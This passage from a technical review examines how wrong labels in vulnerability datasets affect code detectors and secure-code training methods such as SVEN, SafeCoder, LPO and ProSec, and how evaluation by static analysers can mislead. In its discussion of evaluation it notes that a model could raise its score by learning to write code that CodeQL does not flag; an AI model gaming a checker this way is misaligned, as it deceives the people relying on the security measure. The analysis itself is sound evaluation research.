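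Scores on single functions can look much higher. *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation of code models, reports an F1 of 73.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69.2% for GPT-5 on PrimeVul functions. These scores are not comparable with StarCoder2's 3.09%, because F1 depends on the share of test functions that are vulnerable. Claude's accuracy was 69.5%, which is consistent with its F1 only if at least 43% of the test functions were vulnerable. If half were vulnerable, a program that flagged every function would have an F1 of 66.7%. *TREAT* still describes telling similar functions apart as a significant obstacle.

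None of these tests measures how well AI finds flaws when it can access the whole program. The agent in *VulValidate* had that access and triggered a defect in most of the PrimeVul functions labelled vulnerable, but it could also read the fix.

### Testing on an independent dataset

If wrong training labels damage detectors, detectors trained on cleaner datasets should do better on an independent test. Li, Bui and colleagues trained UniXcoder on several datasets and tested each version on BenchVul, their hand-checked test set. The table gives accuracy on BenchVul's C and C++ examples, where guessing would score 0.5. The estimates of label accuracy come from Ding and colleagues, who took some of them from the earlier audit by Chen and colleagues. VulnPatchPairs consists of pairs taken from Devign.

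| Training dataset | Estimated label accuracy | Score on its own test set | Score on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 25% | 0.776 | 0.552 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 0.595 | 0.517 |
| CVEfixes | 51.7% | 0.713 | 0.621 |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 0.588 | 0.697 |
| PrimeVul | 86–92% | 0.549 | 0.706 |

Detectors trained on datasets with more accurate labels generally did better on BenchVul, but the pattern was nearly reversed on the datasets' own test sets. A researcher who chose training data by those test scores would pick Big-Vul, but the detector trained on it flagged nearly every function in BenchVul. It caught 98.7% of the vulnerable functions, but only 52.8% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

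Five datasets are too few to establish that label accuracy caused the differences. They also differ in size, programming language and types of weakness. BenchVul favours flaws that a reader can understand from one function, which may suit PrimeVul because many of its examples come from commits that changed only one function.

A comparison within the same study controls for some of this. Li, Bui and colleagues built TitanVul by merging seven datasets, removing duplicates, and using language models to discard changes that did not fix a security flaw or that a reader could not understand from one function. UniXcoder scored 0.767 on the whole of BenchVul after training on TitanVul, compared with 0.647 after training on the much larger unfiltered collection.

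Even here, cleaner labels may not fully explain the result. The same team built TitanVul and BenchVul and used language models to filter both, so the two sets may resemble each other in ways unrelated to label accuracy. The team also had language models write some of BenchVul's functions where real examples of a weakness were scarce.

### Detectors that only count words

Wrong labels distort a detector most when they follow a pattern it can learn. For example, if a security fix also renames a function throughout a project, a detector can learn to flag the old name.

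To see how well a detector could perform using only such cues, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model on how often each word occurs in a function. The model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Word counts ignore the order of the code, which often determines whether the code is safe. In the repaired `read_name`, moving the length check to after the copy would bring back the buffer overflow without changing any word count.

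| Dataset and measure | Best published detector | Word counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Devign, accuracy | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The Big-Vul result is the most informative, because vulnerable functions are rare in that dataset and guessing would score far below the F1 of 0.86. Devign's F1 is less informative because nearly half of its functions are labeled vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would score about 0.63. Accuracy is better evidence for Devign, since calling everything safe would score only about 0.54.

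Risse and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not prove that published detectors rely on such cues. Some words may also be legitimate evidence, since a function that calls `memcpy` is more likely to contain an overflow than one that doesn't. But the experiment does show that a high score on Big-Vul is possible without any information about the order in which a program does things. The much lower score on DiverseVul suggests that it contains fewer such shortcuts, although a different simple model might exploit others.

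### Random noise and mined noise

Researchers can study wrong labels in a controlled way by adding errors to clean data at a chosen rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, did this with 75,000 Java programs, training models to identify which of 250 programming problems each program solved. They added errors only to the training labels, changing a label either to a random other problem or always to the next problem in the list. The table gives accuracy on clean test data.

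| Model | No errors | 50% random errors | 40% patterned errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, not pretrained | 93.0% | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| CodeBERT | 98.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 98.3% | 96.5% | 87.9% |
| UniXcoder | 98.4% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

The pretrained models lost only about 2 points when half the labels were random, but they lost 8 to 12 points when there were fewer errors and those errors followed a pattern. Random errors do little harm when they are spread across 250 classes. If half the programs for one problem are mislabeled at random, each of the 249 wrong labels is given to only about 0.2% of those programs, so the correct label is still by far the most common.

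Vulnerability detection lacks this protection because it has only two classes. Every wrong label falls in the one other class, and at a random error rate of 50% the labels would contain no information. The small loss in the Java experiment is therefore no reason to think that a detector could tolerate the same error rate.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in the class that the detector is supposed to find. About 6% of Big-Vul's functions are labeled "vulnerable". If half of those labels are wrong and all the others are correct, only 3% of the dataset's labels are wrong.

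Errors made by a labelling rule may be even harder for a model to overcome, because they depend on the content of the example. The closest evidence comes from text classification. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found that the language model BERT lost only about 10% of its accuracy on English news after they made 70% of the training labels wrong at random. On Hausa news, where simple rules had produced the labels and about half were wrong, it lost up to 35%. One rule labelled an article "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or capital.

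BERT could learn the rule along with its mistakes. With random errors, the model's predictions usually fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones, so the two groups were easy to tell apart during training. This difference was much smaller with rule-made errors. Dataset size may explain some of the larger loss, because the Hausa dataset had only 2,045 training examples and the English one had 108,000. But *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) also found that errors that depend on an example's content are the hardest for a model to handle.

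Labels mined from code commits also come from a rule, which marks a function as vulnerable if a security fix changed it. The resulting errors cluster in particular commits and projects and mostly affect one class. Adding random noise is therefore a poor way to estimate their effect and probably understates it. Wang and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested methods for finding wrong labels, which worked well on artificial errors but poorly on real ones.

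Noise experiments of this kind also keep the test labels clean, so any damage lowers the score. In a mined dataset, the same rule labels the training and test functions, so a detector that has learned the rule's mistakes scores higher by repeating them. This inflated LineVul's F1 on Big-Vul, which was 0.855 and dropped to 0.594 after the test set was corrected.

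## How does label noise affect models trained to write secure code?

While a vulnerability detector learns from one label for a whole function, a model that writes code learns from the text that differs between the vulnerable and fixed versions. A mislabelled pair therefore trains it to reproduce whatever the commit changed. Researchers have studied the effects of label noise much less in these models than in detectors. In two comparisons, small, strictly selected datasets gave better results than larger, noisier ones, but the datasets also differed in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of noise.

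### How a fix becomes a training signal

A language model writes code as a series of tokens, which are words, symbols or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, a number that is high when those probabilities are far from what the trainers want.

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called SafeCoder. Each of its security examples consists of an instruction, a secure program and a vulnerable program. In one example, the instruction asks for a function that generates an RSA key. The secure program generates a 2,048-bit key, and the vulnerable program is identical except that its key is 1,024 bits, which is too short.

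SafeCoder compares the programs token by token and builds a mask for each, with a 1 for every token that differs and a 0 for the rest. It then adds two losses:

reward loss = −Σ mₜ log P(sₜ)

penalty loss = −Σ nₜ log(1 − P(vₜ))

Here *m* and *n* are the masks of the secure and vulnerable programs, and P is the probability the model assigns to a token given the instruction and all earlier tokens. In the RSA example, the masks mark only the two numbers. If the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.7, the penalty loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20. Once training has lowered that probability to 0.1, the loss is 0.11. On average, the masks mark about 9% of the tokens in a program.

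SVEN, the earlier method of He and Vechev, leaves the model's weights alone. It learns two prefixes, which are short sequences of numbers that the model processes before the user's code. One steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. SVEN's loss has three terms:

L = L_LM + w₁ L_CT + w₂ L_KL

L_LM = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | c)

L_CT = −Σ mₜ log [P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | not c))]

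L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) KL(P(· | c) ‖ P(·))

In these formulas, *x* is a training program, *c* is its label ("secure" or "vulnerable"), and P(· | c) is the model's output with the matching prefix. The first term makes the changed tokens more likely with the matching prefix, and the second makes them more likely with that prefix than with the wrong one. The third applies only to unchanged tokens and keeps the model's behaviour on them close to the original. With the secure prefix, a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote secure code 92.3% of the time on the researchers' tests, up from 59.1%.

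Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), which Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) present in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, compares the two versions directly. If y⁺ is the secure program and y⁻ the insecure one, then

Δ = (β / |y⁺|) Σ m⁺ₜ log P(y⁺ₜ) − (β / |y⁻|) Σ m⁻ₜ log P(y⁻ₜ)

loss = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ (1 − m⁺ₜ) log P(y⁺ₜ)

The vertical bars stand for a program's length, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are settings. The loss is low when the model prefers the changed tokens of the secure version by more than γ. The last term trains the model on the rest of the secure program. Hasan and colleagues added this term because models trained without it learned to produce incoherent code, which a static analyser may classify as secure.

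When He and colleagues trained on all tokens instead of using the masks, the share of secure programs fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% for Phi-2. But a mask marks every difference between the code before and after a commit, so it identifies the security-related code only if the commit changed nothing else.

### A tangled commit in the loss

Suppose a programmer repairs the buffer overflow in `read_name` and, in the same commit, renames the variable `length` to `size`.

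```
  void read_name(const unsigned char *message) {
      char name[64];
-     int length = message[0];
-     memcpy(name, message + 1, length);
-     save(name, length);
+     int size = message[0];
+     if (size > 64) return;
+     memcpy(name, message + 1, size);
+     save(name, size);
  }
```

The mask for the fixed version marks the eight tokens of the new length check and three other uses of `size`. The mask for the old version marks just three uses of `length`, because the repair only added code. The table shows SafeCoder's two losses for this pair, using invented probabilities for a model that has not yet trained on it.

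| Marked tokens | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| `size`, where the function declares it | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| `size`, two later uses | 0.95 each | 0.10 |
| `if`, the start of the check | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The other seven tokens of the check | 0.20 together | 1.61 |
| `length`, where the function declares it | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `length`, two later uses | 0.95 each | 5.99 |

The check accounts for 3.91 (32%) of the total loss of 12.30, and the new name accounts for the other 68%. The whole penalty falls on the word `length`, although the name didn't cause the overflow. By the two later uses of `length`, the function has already declared a variable with that name, so the model learns to avoid the only correct name there. Enough examples like this could teach it to write code that doesn't compile.

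SVEN has the same weakness. Its third term preserves the model's original behavior only on unchanged tokens, so it doesn't apply to the renamed variable. In LPO, the margin Δ can grow without limit as the probability of `length` approaches zero. Once Δ is well above γ, the first part of the loss is nearly flat. A model could therefore make that part small just by learning the new name, which would leave little gradient for learning the check.

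One training pair that renames `length` to `size` would hardly change a model's behaviour, and a pair that renames `size` to `length` would partly cancel it out. Changes that many programmers make in the same direction, such as replacing an old macro or adding log messages, do not cancel out. They resemble the patterned errors that did more damage than random ones in the experiments on classifiers.

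Some commits in real datasets mix a vulnerability fix with unrelated changes. He and Vechev found one in both CrossVul and Big-Vul that fixes a vulnerability in YARA, a tool for recognising malware, and also replaces the macro `IS_WORD_CHAR` with a function called `_yr_re_is_word_char`. Training on this commit would reward a model for writing the name of a function that exists in only one project.

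### What different errors teach

A pair with no security difference, such as the commit that only renamed a directory, wastes training time and can lead to pointless edits.

A "fixed" version that is still vulnerable can do more harm. If the programmer had repaired `read_name` with `if (length > 255) return;`, the overflow would remain, because `length` is a single byte and can never exceed 255. The masks would mark this useless check, and the model would learn to write code that only looks like a safeguard.

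A repaired function may still contain a second flaw in the code that the repair left unchanged. Such a flaw has little effect on SafeCoder and SVEN, because their security losses cover only the changed tokens. But the last term of LPO's loss rewards the unchanged tokens of the secure version, including any flaw among them, as does ordinary fine-tuning on whole repaired functions.

The effect of a wrong weakness type depends on whether the training method uses the type. Neither SVEN's loss nor SafeCoder's includes it. SafeCoder does use types to balance its data, by copying examples from any combination of type and programming language that has fewer than 20 or 40. A mislabelled example could therefore be copied many times in the wrong group, though the model would still learn sound code from it.

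LPO is more exposed to label errors because Hasan and colleagues first train the model to write an explanation before the code, and the explanation begins with the CWE number. The NVD recorded the Vim flaw as a write instead of a read, so a model trained on it would learn to warn of a write and then add a check that prevents a read.

### Small curated sets against larger ones

He and Vechev tested whether their manual selection was worth the effort. They compared SVEN's 803 inspected pairs with a larger set of 15,207 pairs, which included the 803 and covered every changed program from the commits in the same three source datasets. They trained the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model on each set with the same settings. The model trained on the curated pairs did better on both security and functional correctness, although training on the larger set took about 19 times as long.

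This is good evidence that adding thousands of unchecked pairs can make a model worse, but weaker evidence about the effect of wrong labels, because the inspection also removed genuine fixes that would be useless outside their own project. The researchers also reused settings that suited the curated set, and the larger set might have needed different ones.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*. Their method, Stream of Revision, lets a model correct its code while writing it. The model can produce a special token that signals a correction, copy the code to be replaced, and write the new version. A simple program then makes the substitution. The training examples come from vulnerability-fixing commits, with the old code as the text to copy and the new code as the replacement.

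Yang and colleagues built a strict set from commits that changed a single function in a single place, to limit tangled changes. A looser set allowed up to five functions, with up to five changed places in each. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained on 923 strict examples and one trained on more than 8,000 looser examples showed no statistically significant difference in the security of their C and C++ code. The model trained on the larger set produced noticeably more tokens because it interrupted itself more often to tidy up code. The researchers think noise in the looser set was the likely cause.

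Pairs with no security difference would be expected to have this effect, since a model trained on many clean-up changes presented as corrections learns to make clean-up changes. But the larger set differed in both size and noise. Perhaps 8,000 clean examples would have improved security and the noise cancelled the gain, or perhaps 923 examples were already enough. Another data summary in the same paper lists 1,022 strict and 3,439 looser examples, without explaining why the counts differ.

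Some of these habits persisted even with the strict rule. The model trained on the strict set revised its code in 322 of 1,681 security tests. Yang and colleagues read 40 of the revised programs and judged about a third of the revisions not directly related to security. Most of those were small clean-up edits, which took time but caused no obvious harm. When they switched from ordinary fine-tuning to two preference losses, the model made about three times as many revisions, with similar security. They attribute this to the small amount of data. Preference losses may also amplify any difference between the two versions of the code, including differences unrelated to security.

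Strict selection can leave a dataset without any examples of some weaknesses. Jingxuan He and colleagues used an automated pipeline to find more examples. They searched 145 million commits for security-related words, which left 150,000, and ran CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, on the programs before and after each change. The analysis worked for about 25,000 commits and confirmed a fix in 1,211 of them. After balancing and cleaning, 465 examples remained.

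The pipeline takes every function that a confirmed commit changed, so it can include unrelated edits. Rejecting commits that touch more than 40 lines or more than two files limits these edits, but the commit that renamed `length` in `read_name` would still pass. Even so, adding these examples to SVEN's curated pairs raised the share of secure programs from 74.1% to 92.1% for StarCoder-1B and from 69.2% to 90.9% for Phi-2.

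Much of that gain came from weaknesses missing from SVEN's data, which covers only nine types of weakness. Training on some types helped little with others. On types absent from the combined dataset, SafeCoder clearly improved one of four models, from 57.7% to 67.4%, and left the rest about the same or slightly worse. Removing every doubtful example of a rare weakness may therefore do more harm than leaving the label errors in.

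None of these studies varied the share of wrong pairs while holding the number of pairs constant, so they give no estimate of how much security a model loses when, say, 20% or 50% of its training pairs are wrong. The two comparisons of curated and looser sets also used models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and larger models might respond differently.

### Gains from uncurated commits

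Noisy data can still be better than none. In *An Exploratory Study on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Secure Code Generation*, Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models on 4,900 vulnerability-fixing commits from Big-Vul, CVEfixes and a collection of Android fixes. They did not check the commits for unrelated changes. The commits changed 32,244 functions, an average of more than six per commit, so many of the changed functions probably had nothing to do with the vulnerability.

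The training was simpler than SVEN's or SafeCoder's because the models trained only on the repaired code, with no vulnerable version to avoid and no mask. The researchers prepared the same commits in four forms (whole files, changed functions, the blocks of code around each change, and changed lines alone) and tried two methods that adjust a small part of a model. They tested 32 combinations in all, across two languages. Each model generated 780 programs per language, and CodeQL checked the ones that compiled.

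The share of secure programs rose in 23 of the 32 combinations. The increases were mostly small, and Li, Rabbi and colleagues call the improvements from whole files marginal. The table shows the best result for each model and language.

| Model and language | Training text | Secure share of programs that compiled | Secure programs out of 780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2, C | Blocks | 56.0% → 62.4% | 403 → 444 |
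| CodeGen2, C++ | Functions | 62.4% → 64.2% | 390 → 344 |
| CodeLlama, C | Blocks | 60.4% → 60.7% | 443 → 397 |
| CodeLlama, C++ | Functions | 59.7% → 65.1% | 384 → 343 |

The last column shows that in three of the four rows, the tuned model wrote fewer secure programs than before, because more of its programs failed to compile. The secure share rose only because the researchers excluded those failures when calculating it. One other combination improved both the share and the number of secure programs for CodeLlama in C++, raising the number to 421.

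The most common cause of failure was using a name the program had never declared. Li, Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up patterns that work only in the training projects. For example, if a commit calls a project's own helper function, a model may learn to call that function in programs where it doesn't exist.

Training on smaller pieces usually worked better than training on whole files, and the researchers think this is because smaller pieces leave out irrelevant code. That fits the idea that tangled changes do harm. But training on changed lines alone often gave the worst results, probably because a model learns little about when to use a line without seeing the code around it.

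More data did not reliably help either. In a separate test on one family of memory errors, Li, Rabbi and colleagues increased the training set from 100 commits to 507, after removing files that were irrelevant to the fixes. The share of secure programs rose in five of eight cases and fell in three. With one training method, CodeGen2's share rose from 62.5% to 79.2% in C but fell from 81.2% to 62.5% in C++. Each figure comes from at most 90 programs written for three tasks, so much of this variation could be chance.

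SVEN and SafeCoder both report gains of about 30 percentage points, far larger than any in this study. Cleaner data may be one reason, but the training methods also differ. Removing either the masks or the penalty from SafeCoder reduced its gain by 5 to 12 points, so their absence from this study probably explains part of the gap.

Yang and colleagues found something similar on their own data. A model trained to write the repaired functions gained about 2 points over the original model in both C and C++, while one trained on the same commits presented as corrections gained 9 points in C and 7 in C++. How a method presents a fix can therefore matter at least as much as which fixes the dataset contains.

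### Why researchers turned to synthetic pairs

Besides being noisy, mined data are scarce, as SafeCoder's search showed. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProSec* that this is partly because programmers avoid or correct most insecure code before committing it. The mistakes a language model makes may therefore be rare in public commits.

ProSec trains a model on examples drawn from its own flawed code. A second language model takes an ordinary programming task and a CWE entry and writes a new task that is likely to elicit that weakness. The model under training attempts the task several times, and a static analyser checks its code for flaws. If the analyser finds one, the model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the code. A repaired version that the analyser accepts becomes the preferred example in a preference pair. The loss is like the first part of LPO's, but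 without masks.

Generating fixes with a model avoids tangled commits, since nobody is merging a repair with other work, although the model may still change more than it needs to. It also supplies far more data. Xu and colleagues compared the generated data with SafeCoder's on a sample of their tests, using the same base model and kind of training.

| Training data | Vulnerable programs |
|---|---|
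| None | 40.8% |
| SafeCoder's pairs | 33.1% |
| ProSec's pairs, cut to the same number | 28.9% |
| All of ProSec's pairs | 25.0% |

About half of ProSec's advantage remains when the datasets are the same size. That remaining advantage could come from fewer wrong labels or from training pairs that include the model's own mistakes. The tests may also favour ProSec because they use the same family of analysers that labelled its data.

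Yang and colleagues later applied both methods to three models and tested them in six programming languages. SafeCoder, however, had the higher average security score each time, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. This suggests that synthetic pairs are not always better than mined ones, although the study compared complete methods and so does not isolate the effect of the data.

### The errors in synthetic pairs

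In a synthetic pair, "secure" usually means that an analyser found no issues. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs for LPO. The analysers CodeQL and Bandit still reported security issues in 37.4% of the supposedly secure versions. Some of these still had the original flaw, and others had a different one.

After GPT-4o revised its code once in response to analyser warnings, 12.7% of pairs still had a "secure" version that was flagged. Three rounds reduced this to 9.4%, but the programs became so overengineered that training on them made models worse at ordinary coding. The researchers therefore stopped after one round and kept the roughly 1,270 flagged pairs. The true number of bad pairs could be higher or lower, because analysers miss real flaws and raise false alarms.

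These errors are the more harmful kind, in which the model learns from insecure code presented as a good example. The errors in mined pairs are probably more often irrelevant changes. A single error rate for both would hide that difference.

A model can also learn the wrong habit from synthetic pairs that are each correct. If a function that cleans user input appears only in the preferred versions, the model may learn to call it everywhere, even in a program that only prints text. Xu and colleagues countered this by adding pairs for ordinary tasks, where the preferred answer is the ordinary code.

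Their experiments show that a security score can be misleading without that protection. When they kept only a tenth of the additional pairs, the share of vulnerable programs fell to about 6%, but the model's score on ordinary programming tasks dropped to 15%, compared with 43% before any security training. With more of the additional pairs, about a quarter of the programs were vulnerable and the model was as useful as it had been before the training.

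In some newer datasets, a model also chooses the tasks. *SecPI* (2026), which trains reasoning models to write secure code, used OpenAI's o3-mini to select 1,327 programming problems from a synthetic collection of 487,000. The model kept a problem if a plausible solution could contain a weakness from the CWE catalogue. A mistake at that step adds an irrelevant task or removes a useful one, which is less serious than presenting vulnerable code as secure.

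Examples written by people avoid only some of these problems. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code they had written themselves and checked with CodeQL. Fine-tuning removed more weaknesses than any of the three prompting methods they tried, but the training examples were solutions to the same ten tasks used for testing. Some of the fixes also introduced new weaknesses, often in code meant to validate user input.

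### An audit of a published fine-tuning set

SecureCode is a public dataset of conversations in which a developer asks for code and receives a vulnerable version, an explanation and a secure version. Its author later had AI agents check the examples and reported the results in *We Fact-Checked Our Own Security Dataset. Here's What We Fixed*. The author told the agents to try to refute each claim and kept only the claims they could not refute.

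The secure code held up well. Of 1,412 examples about web security, the audit found 25 with a serious defect, or 1.8%.

| Defect | Examples |
|---|---|
| The answer was about a different problem from the one in the request or label | 14 |
| The "secure" version still had the flaw | 7 |
| The "secure" version fixed some other flaw | 4 |

In several of the mislabelled examples, the developer asked how to store passwords safely and the answer addressed an unrelated vulnerability. One of the "secure" versions that were still vulnerable had an authorisation check that failed because the program evaluated its conditions in the wrong order.

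The audit also removed three of 750 examples about the security of AI systems. One was supposed to keep passwords and other secrets out of training data by measuring the randomness of each piece of text, since secrets tend to look random. Its randomness function always returned zero, so the program never removed anything. A model trained on this example would learn to write code that looks protective but does nothing, much like the check against 255.

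The references were much worse than the code. Among 1,379 references to CVE records and security incidents in the web examples, the audit found 802 CVE numbers that did not belong to the flaw shown. Of the 747 AI examples, 613 had background notes that described invented incidents as real, some with exact costs. According to the author, the CVE numbers in the AI conversations themselves were genuine. Wrong references would not necessarily harm a model trained only on the code, but they would mislead anyone who used them to select examples or check the fixes.

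The 1.8% rate is far below the 12.7% of flagged programs that Hasan and colleagues kept, but the two figures measure different things. The SecureCode audit checked whether each example fixed the flaw it was about, whereas the analysers reported any issue in the program. The agents may also have missed some defects, and the author does not estimate how many.

The author removed the 28 defective examples, added new ones and retrained the whole family of models on the corrected dataset. The post doesn't include security scores from before and after, so we don't know whether the corrections changed the code that the models write. Because so few of the more than two thousand examples were defective, the effect on an overall score would probably be too small to notice.

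## Can tests of secure code generation show the damage?

The security gains reported for SVEN and SafeCoder, which train models on vulnerable/fixed pairs, come from a test that doesn't check whether the code works. Researchers give the model the start of a program in which a flaw would be easy to write, such as a web page that looks up an email address in a database. The model completes the program many times. The researchers discard duplicates and programs that don't compile, run a static analyser (usually CodeQL) on the rest, and report a security rate:

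security rate = programs the analyser accepts / distinct programs that compile

This rate can hide the damage that tangled commits seem likely to do. For example, commits that also rename variables could teach a model to write code that doesn't compile, and the test discards such programs. A Python program with an undeclared name still parses, so the test still counts it, and a security analyser wouldn't reject it for that error.

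Discarding duplicates also distorts the security rate. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, the rate after deduplication is 50%, although a programmer would get secure code only one time in ten.

### The analyser's own mistakes

An analyser's verdict is a label, and it can be wrong just as a label mined from a commit can. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, give an example of each kind of error. CodeQL raised a false alarm on code like this:

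```
char text[100];
double share = (double) rand() / RAND_MAX;
sprintf(text, "%.2f", share);
```

`sprintf` writes text into a buffer without checking its size, which is often dangerous. Here the number is between 0 and 1, so the text is only four characters long, such as "0.37". CodeQL missed the flaw in code like this:

```
struct user *u = malloc(sizeof(struct user));
u->active = 0;
```

`malloc` asks for memory and returns an empty pointer if it can't get any, in which case the next line crashes the program.

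The researchers read 40 programs, half of which CodeQL had flagged. They judged one flagged program secure and two accepted programs vulnerable, so CodeQL had caught 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs (90.5%). That figure is probably too high, because flagged programs are usually less than half of the total. Suppose CodeQL accepts 800 of 1,000 programs, with the same error rate in each group. Then 80 of the accepted programs are vulnerable and 10 of the 200 flagged programs are secure. CodeQL has caught 190 of 270 vulnerable programs (70%), and the true share of secure programs is 73% instead of 80%.

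Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) got far less favourable results when they manually checked programs written by a Mistral model hardened with SVEN. Their paper, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (since retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*), describes a sample of 44 programs, but its counts add up to 42, half of which were vulnerable.

| Checker | Flaws found, of 21 | False alarms on 21 secure programs |
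|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B (language model) | 21 | 21 |

Llama flagged every program, so its verdicts can't distinguish secure code from vulnerable code. The two results for CodeQL probably differ because of the tasks. Sun, Zhang and colleagues used prompts from an earlier benchmark built around flaws that CodeQL can recognise, and 12 of their 41 CodeQL rules are specific to those prompts. Dai and colleagues used tasks that were not chosen to suit CodeQL.

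Human verdicts can also be disputed. Dai and colleagues say CodeQL missed a flaw in a program that runs a user-supplied backup script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task was to run that script.

Analyser errors tend to shrink the measured difference between two models. If an analyser catches a share *r* of flaws and raises false alarms on a share *f* of secure programs, then

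measured difference = (*r* − *f*) × true difference

CodeQL found 2 of 21 flaws and raised no false alarms. At that detection rate, a real difference of 30 percentage points would appear as about 3 points, and harm from bad training data would be just as hard to see.

The formula assumes that the analyser makes errors at the same rates for both models, which may not hold for SafeCoder. CodeQL confirmed the fixes in SafeCoder's newly mined training data and also checked the code that SafeCoder wrote. A flaw that CodeQL can't recognise is therefore absent from that data and goes undetected in the test. The model could also improve its score by learning to write code in ways that CodeQL doesn't flag.

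### Secure code that does not work

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeGuard+, a benchmark that checks the same programs for both security and correctness. Its 91 prompts cover 34 weakness types, and each prompt has a unit test that runs the program and checks the result. A program counts as secure only if two analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, both accept it.

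The benchmark's main measure, secure-pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* answers is both secure and correct. If a model gives *n* answers to a prompt and *s* of them are both, then

secure-pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over all prompts. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that every chosen answer fails. If 2 of 10 answers are both secure and correct, secure-pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 0.20, and secure-pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. For *k* = 1, the measure is simply the share of good answers.

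One prompt describes a web page that greets a visitor by name. An insecure version would let an attacker submit a script in place of the name. The model CodeGen had a security rate of 22.8% on this prompt, and SVEN raised it to 100%. But only 4% of SVEN's answers were both secure and correct, compared with 18% of CodeGen's.

On 11 of the 33 prompts about weakness types in its training data, SVEN's security rate was equal to or higher than the original model's, but its secure-pass@1 was lower. In one case, the program was supposed to delete an address from a mailing list, but SVEN wrote an incomplete database query, `SELECT ?`. In another, it wrote only comments. The table shows the results for all 91 prompts.

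| Measure | CodeGen | CodeGen with SVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Security rate | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Correct answers | 49.9% | 43.0% |
| Secure share of correct answers | 40.9% | 51.8% |
| Both secure and correct (secure-pass@1) | 26.1% | 29.1% |

SVEN's correct answers were more often secure, so the training taught the model something about security. But SVEN gave fewer correct answers, which reduced an apparent gain of 18 points to 3. Fu and colleagues were also presenting a rival method, constrained decoding, which makes the model include certain safe phrases as it writes. The method reached 51.3% on secure-pass@1 with CodeGen, using requirements the researchers had specified by hand.

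Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec, which keeps rewriting the prompt until an analyser finds no more flaws. They used five small open models and more than 2,300 Python tasks from two benchmarks, BigCodeBench and an extended version of SecCodePLT. A program counted as a success only if it passed all its unit tests and none of three analysers flagged it. On BigCodeBench, every method except constrained decoding lowered this joint score.

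PromSec was also tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of programs that passed the Bandit analyser rose from 75% to 85%, but the share that worked fell from 51% to 32%, and the joint score fell from 32% to 24%.

To see how the programs had broken, the researchers looked at BigCodeBench tasks for which DeepSeek-Coder had originally written a working program with a security flaw. For 47% of these tasks, adding SVEN produced a program that the analysers accepted but that no longer worked. In three quarters of those cases, the risky code was missing. A few programs contained only nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated many times.

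Bad training pairs can't explain all of these failures, because PromSec also breaks programs even though it doesn't retrain the model that writes them. A joint test can therefore reveal damage without identifying its cause.

Security training can also improve the joint score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues adjusted a small part of each model's weights using 710 pairs from SVEN's dataset, then trained the model further on ordinary programming tasks. Secure-pass@1 on CodeGuard+ rose for all eight models, from an average of 44.3% to 50.3%. Some of that gain probably comes from the training on ordinary tasks.

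### Testing on familiar weaknesses

SVEN's main test covers the same nine weakness types as its training data, and according to He and colleagues, SafeCoder's test scenarios also correspond to its training set. This overlap is a milder problem than duplicate leakage, because the test prompts aren't copies of training examples. But a model can do well on such tests by learning a few standard substitutions, such as passing a value to a database separately instead of pasting it into the query. The tests also can't detect whether training made the model worse at avoiding other weaknesses.

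On CodeGuard+, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 51.1% for the weakness types in its training data and 27.9% for the rest. The gap may reflect a failure to generalise, or the unfamiliar types may be harder. The original CodeGen's scores on each group with the same sampling method would help distinguish these explanations, but Fu and colleagues don't report them.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues give results for the original models. The table shows security rates averaged over six models and three temperatures, which control how random the output is. DINM, UltraEdit and DEFER edit or extend a small part of the model, while CoSec uses a second model to steer the original.

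| Method | Nine types in the training data | 17 other types |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| DINM | 78.1% | 58.5% |
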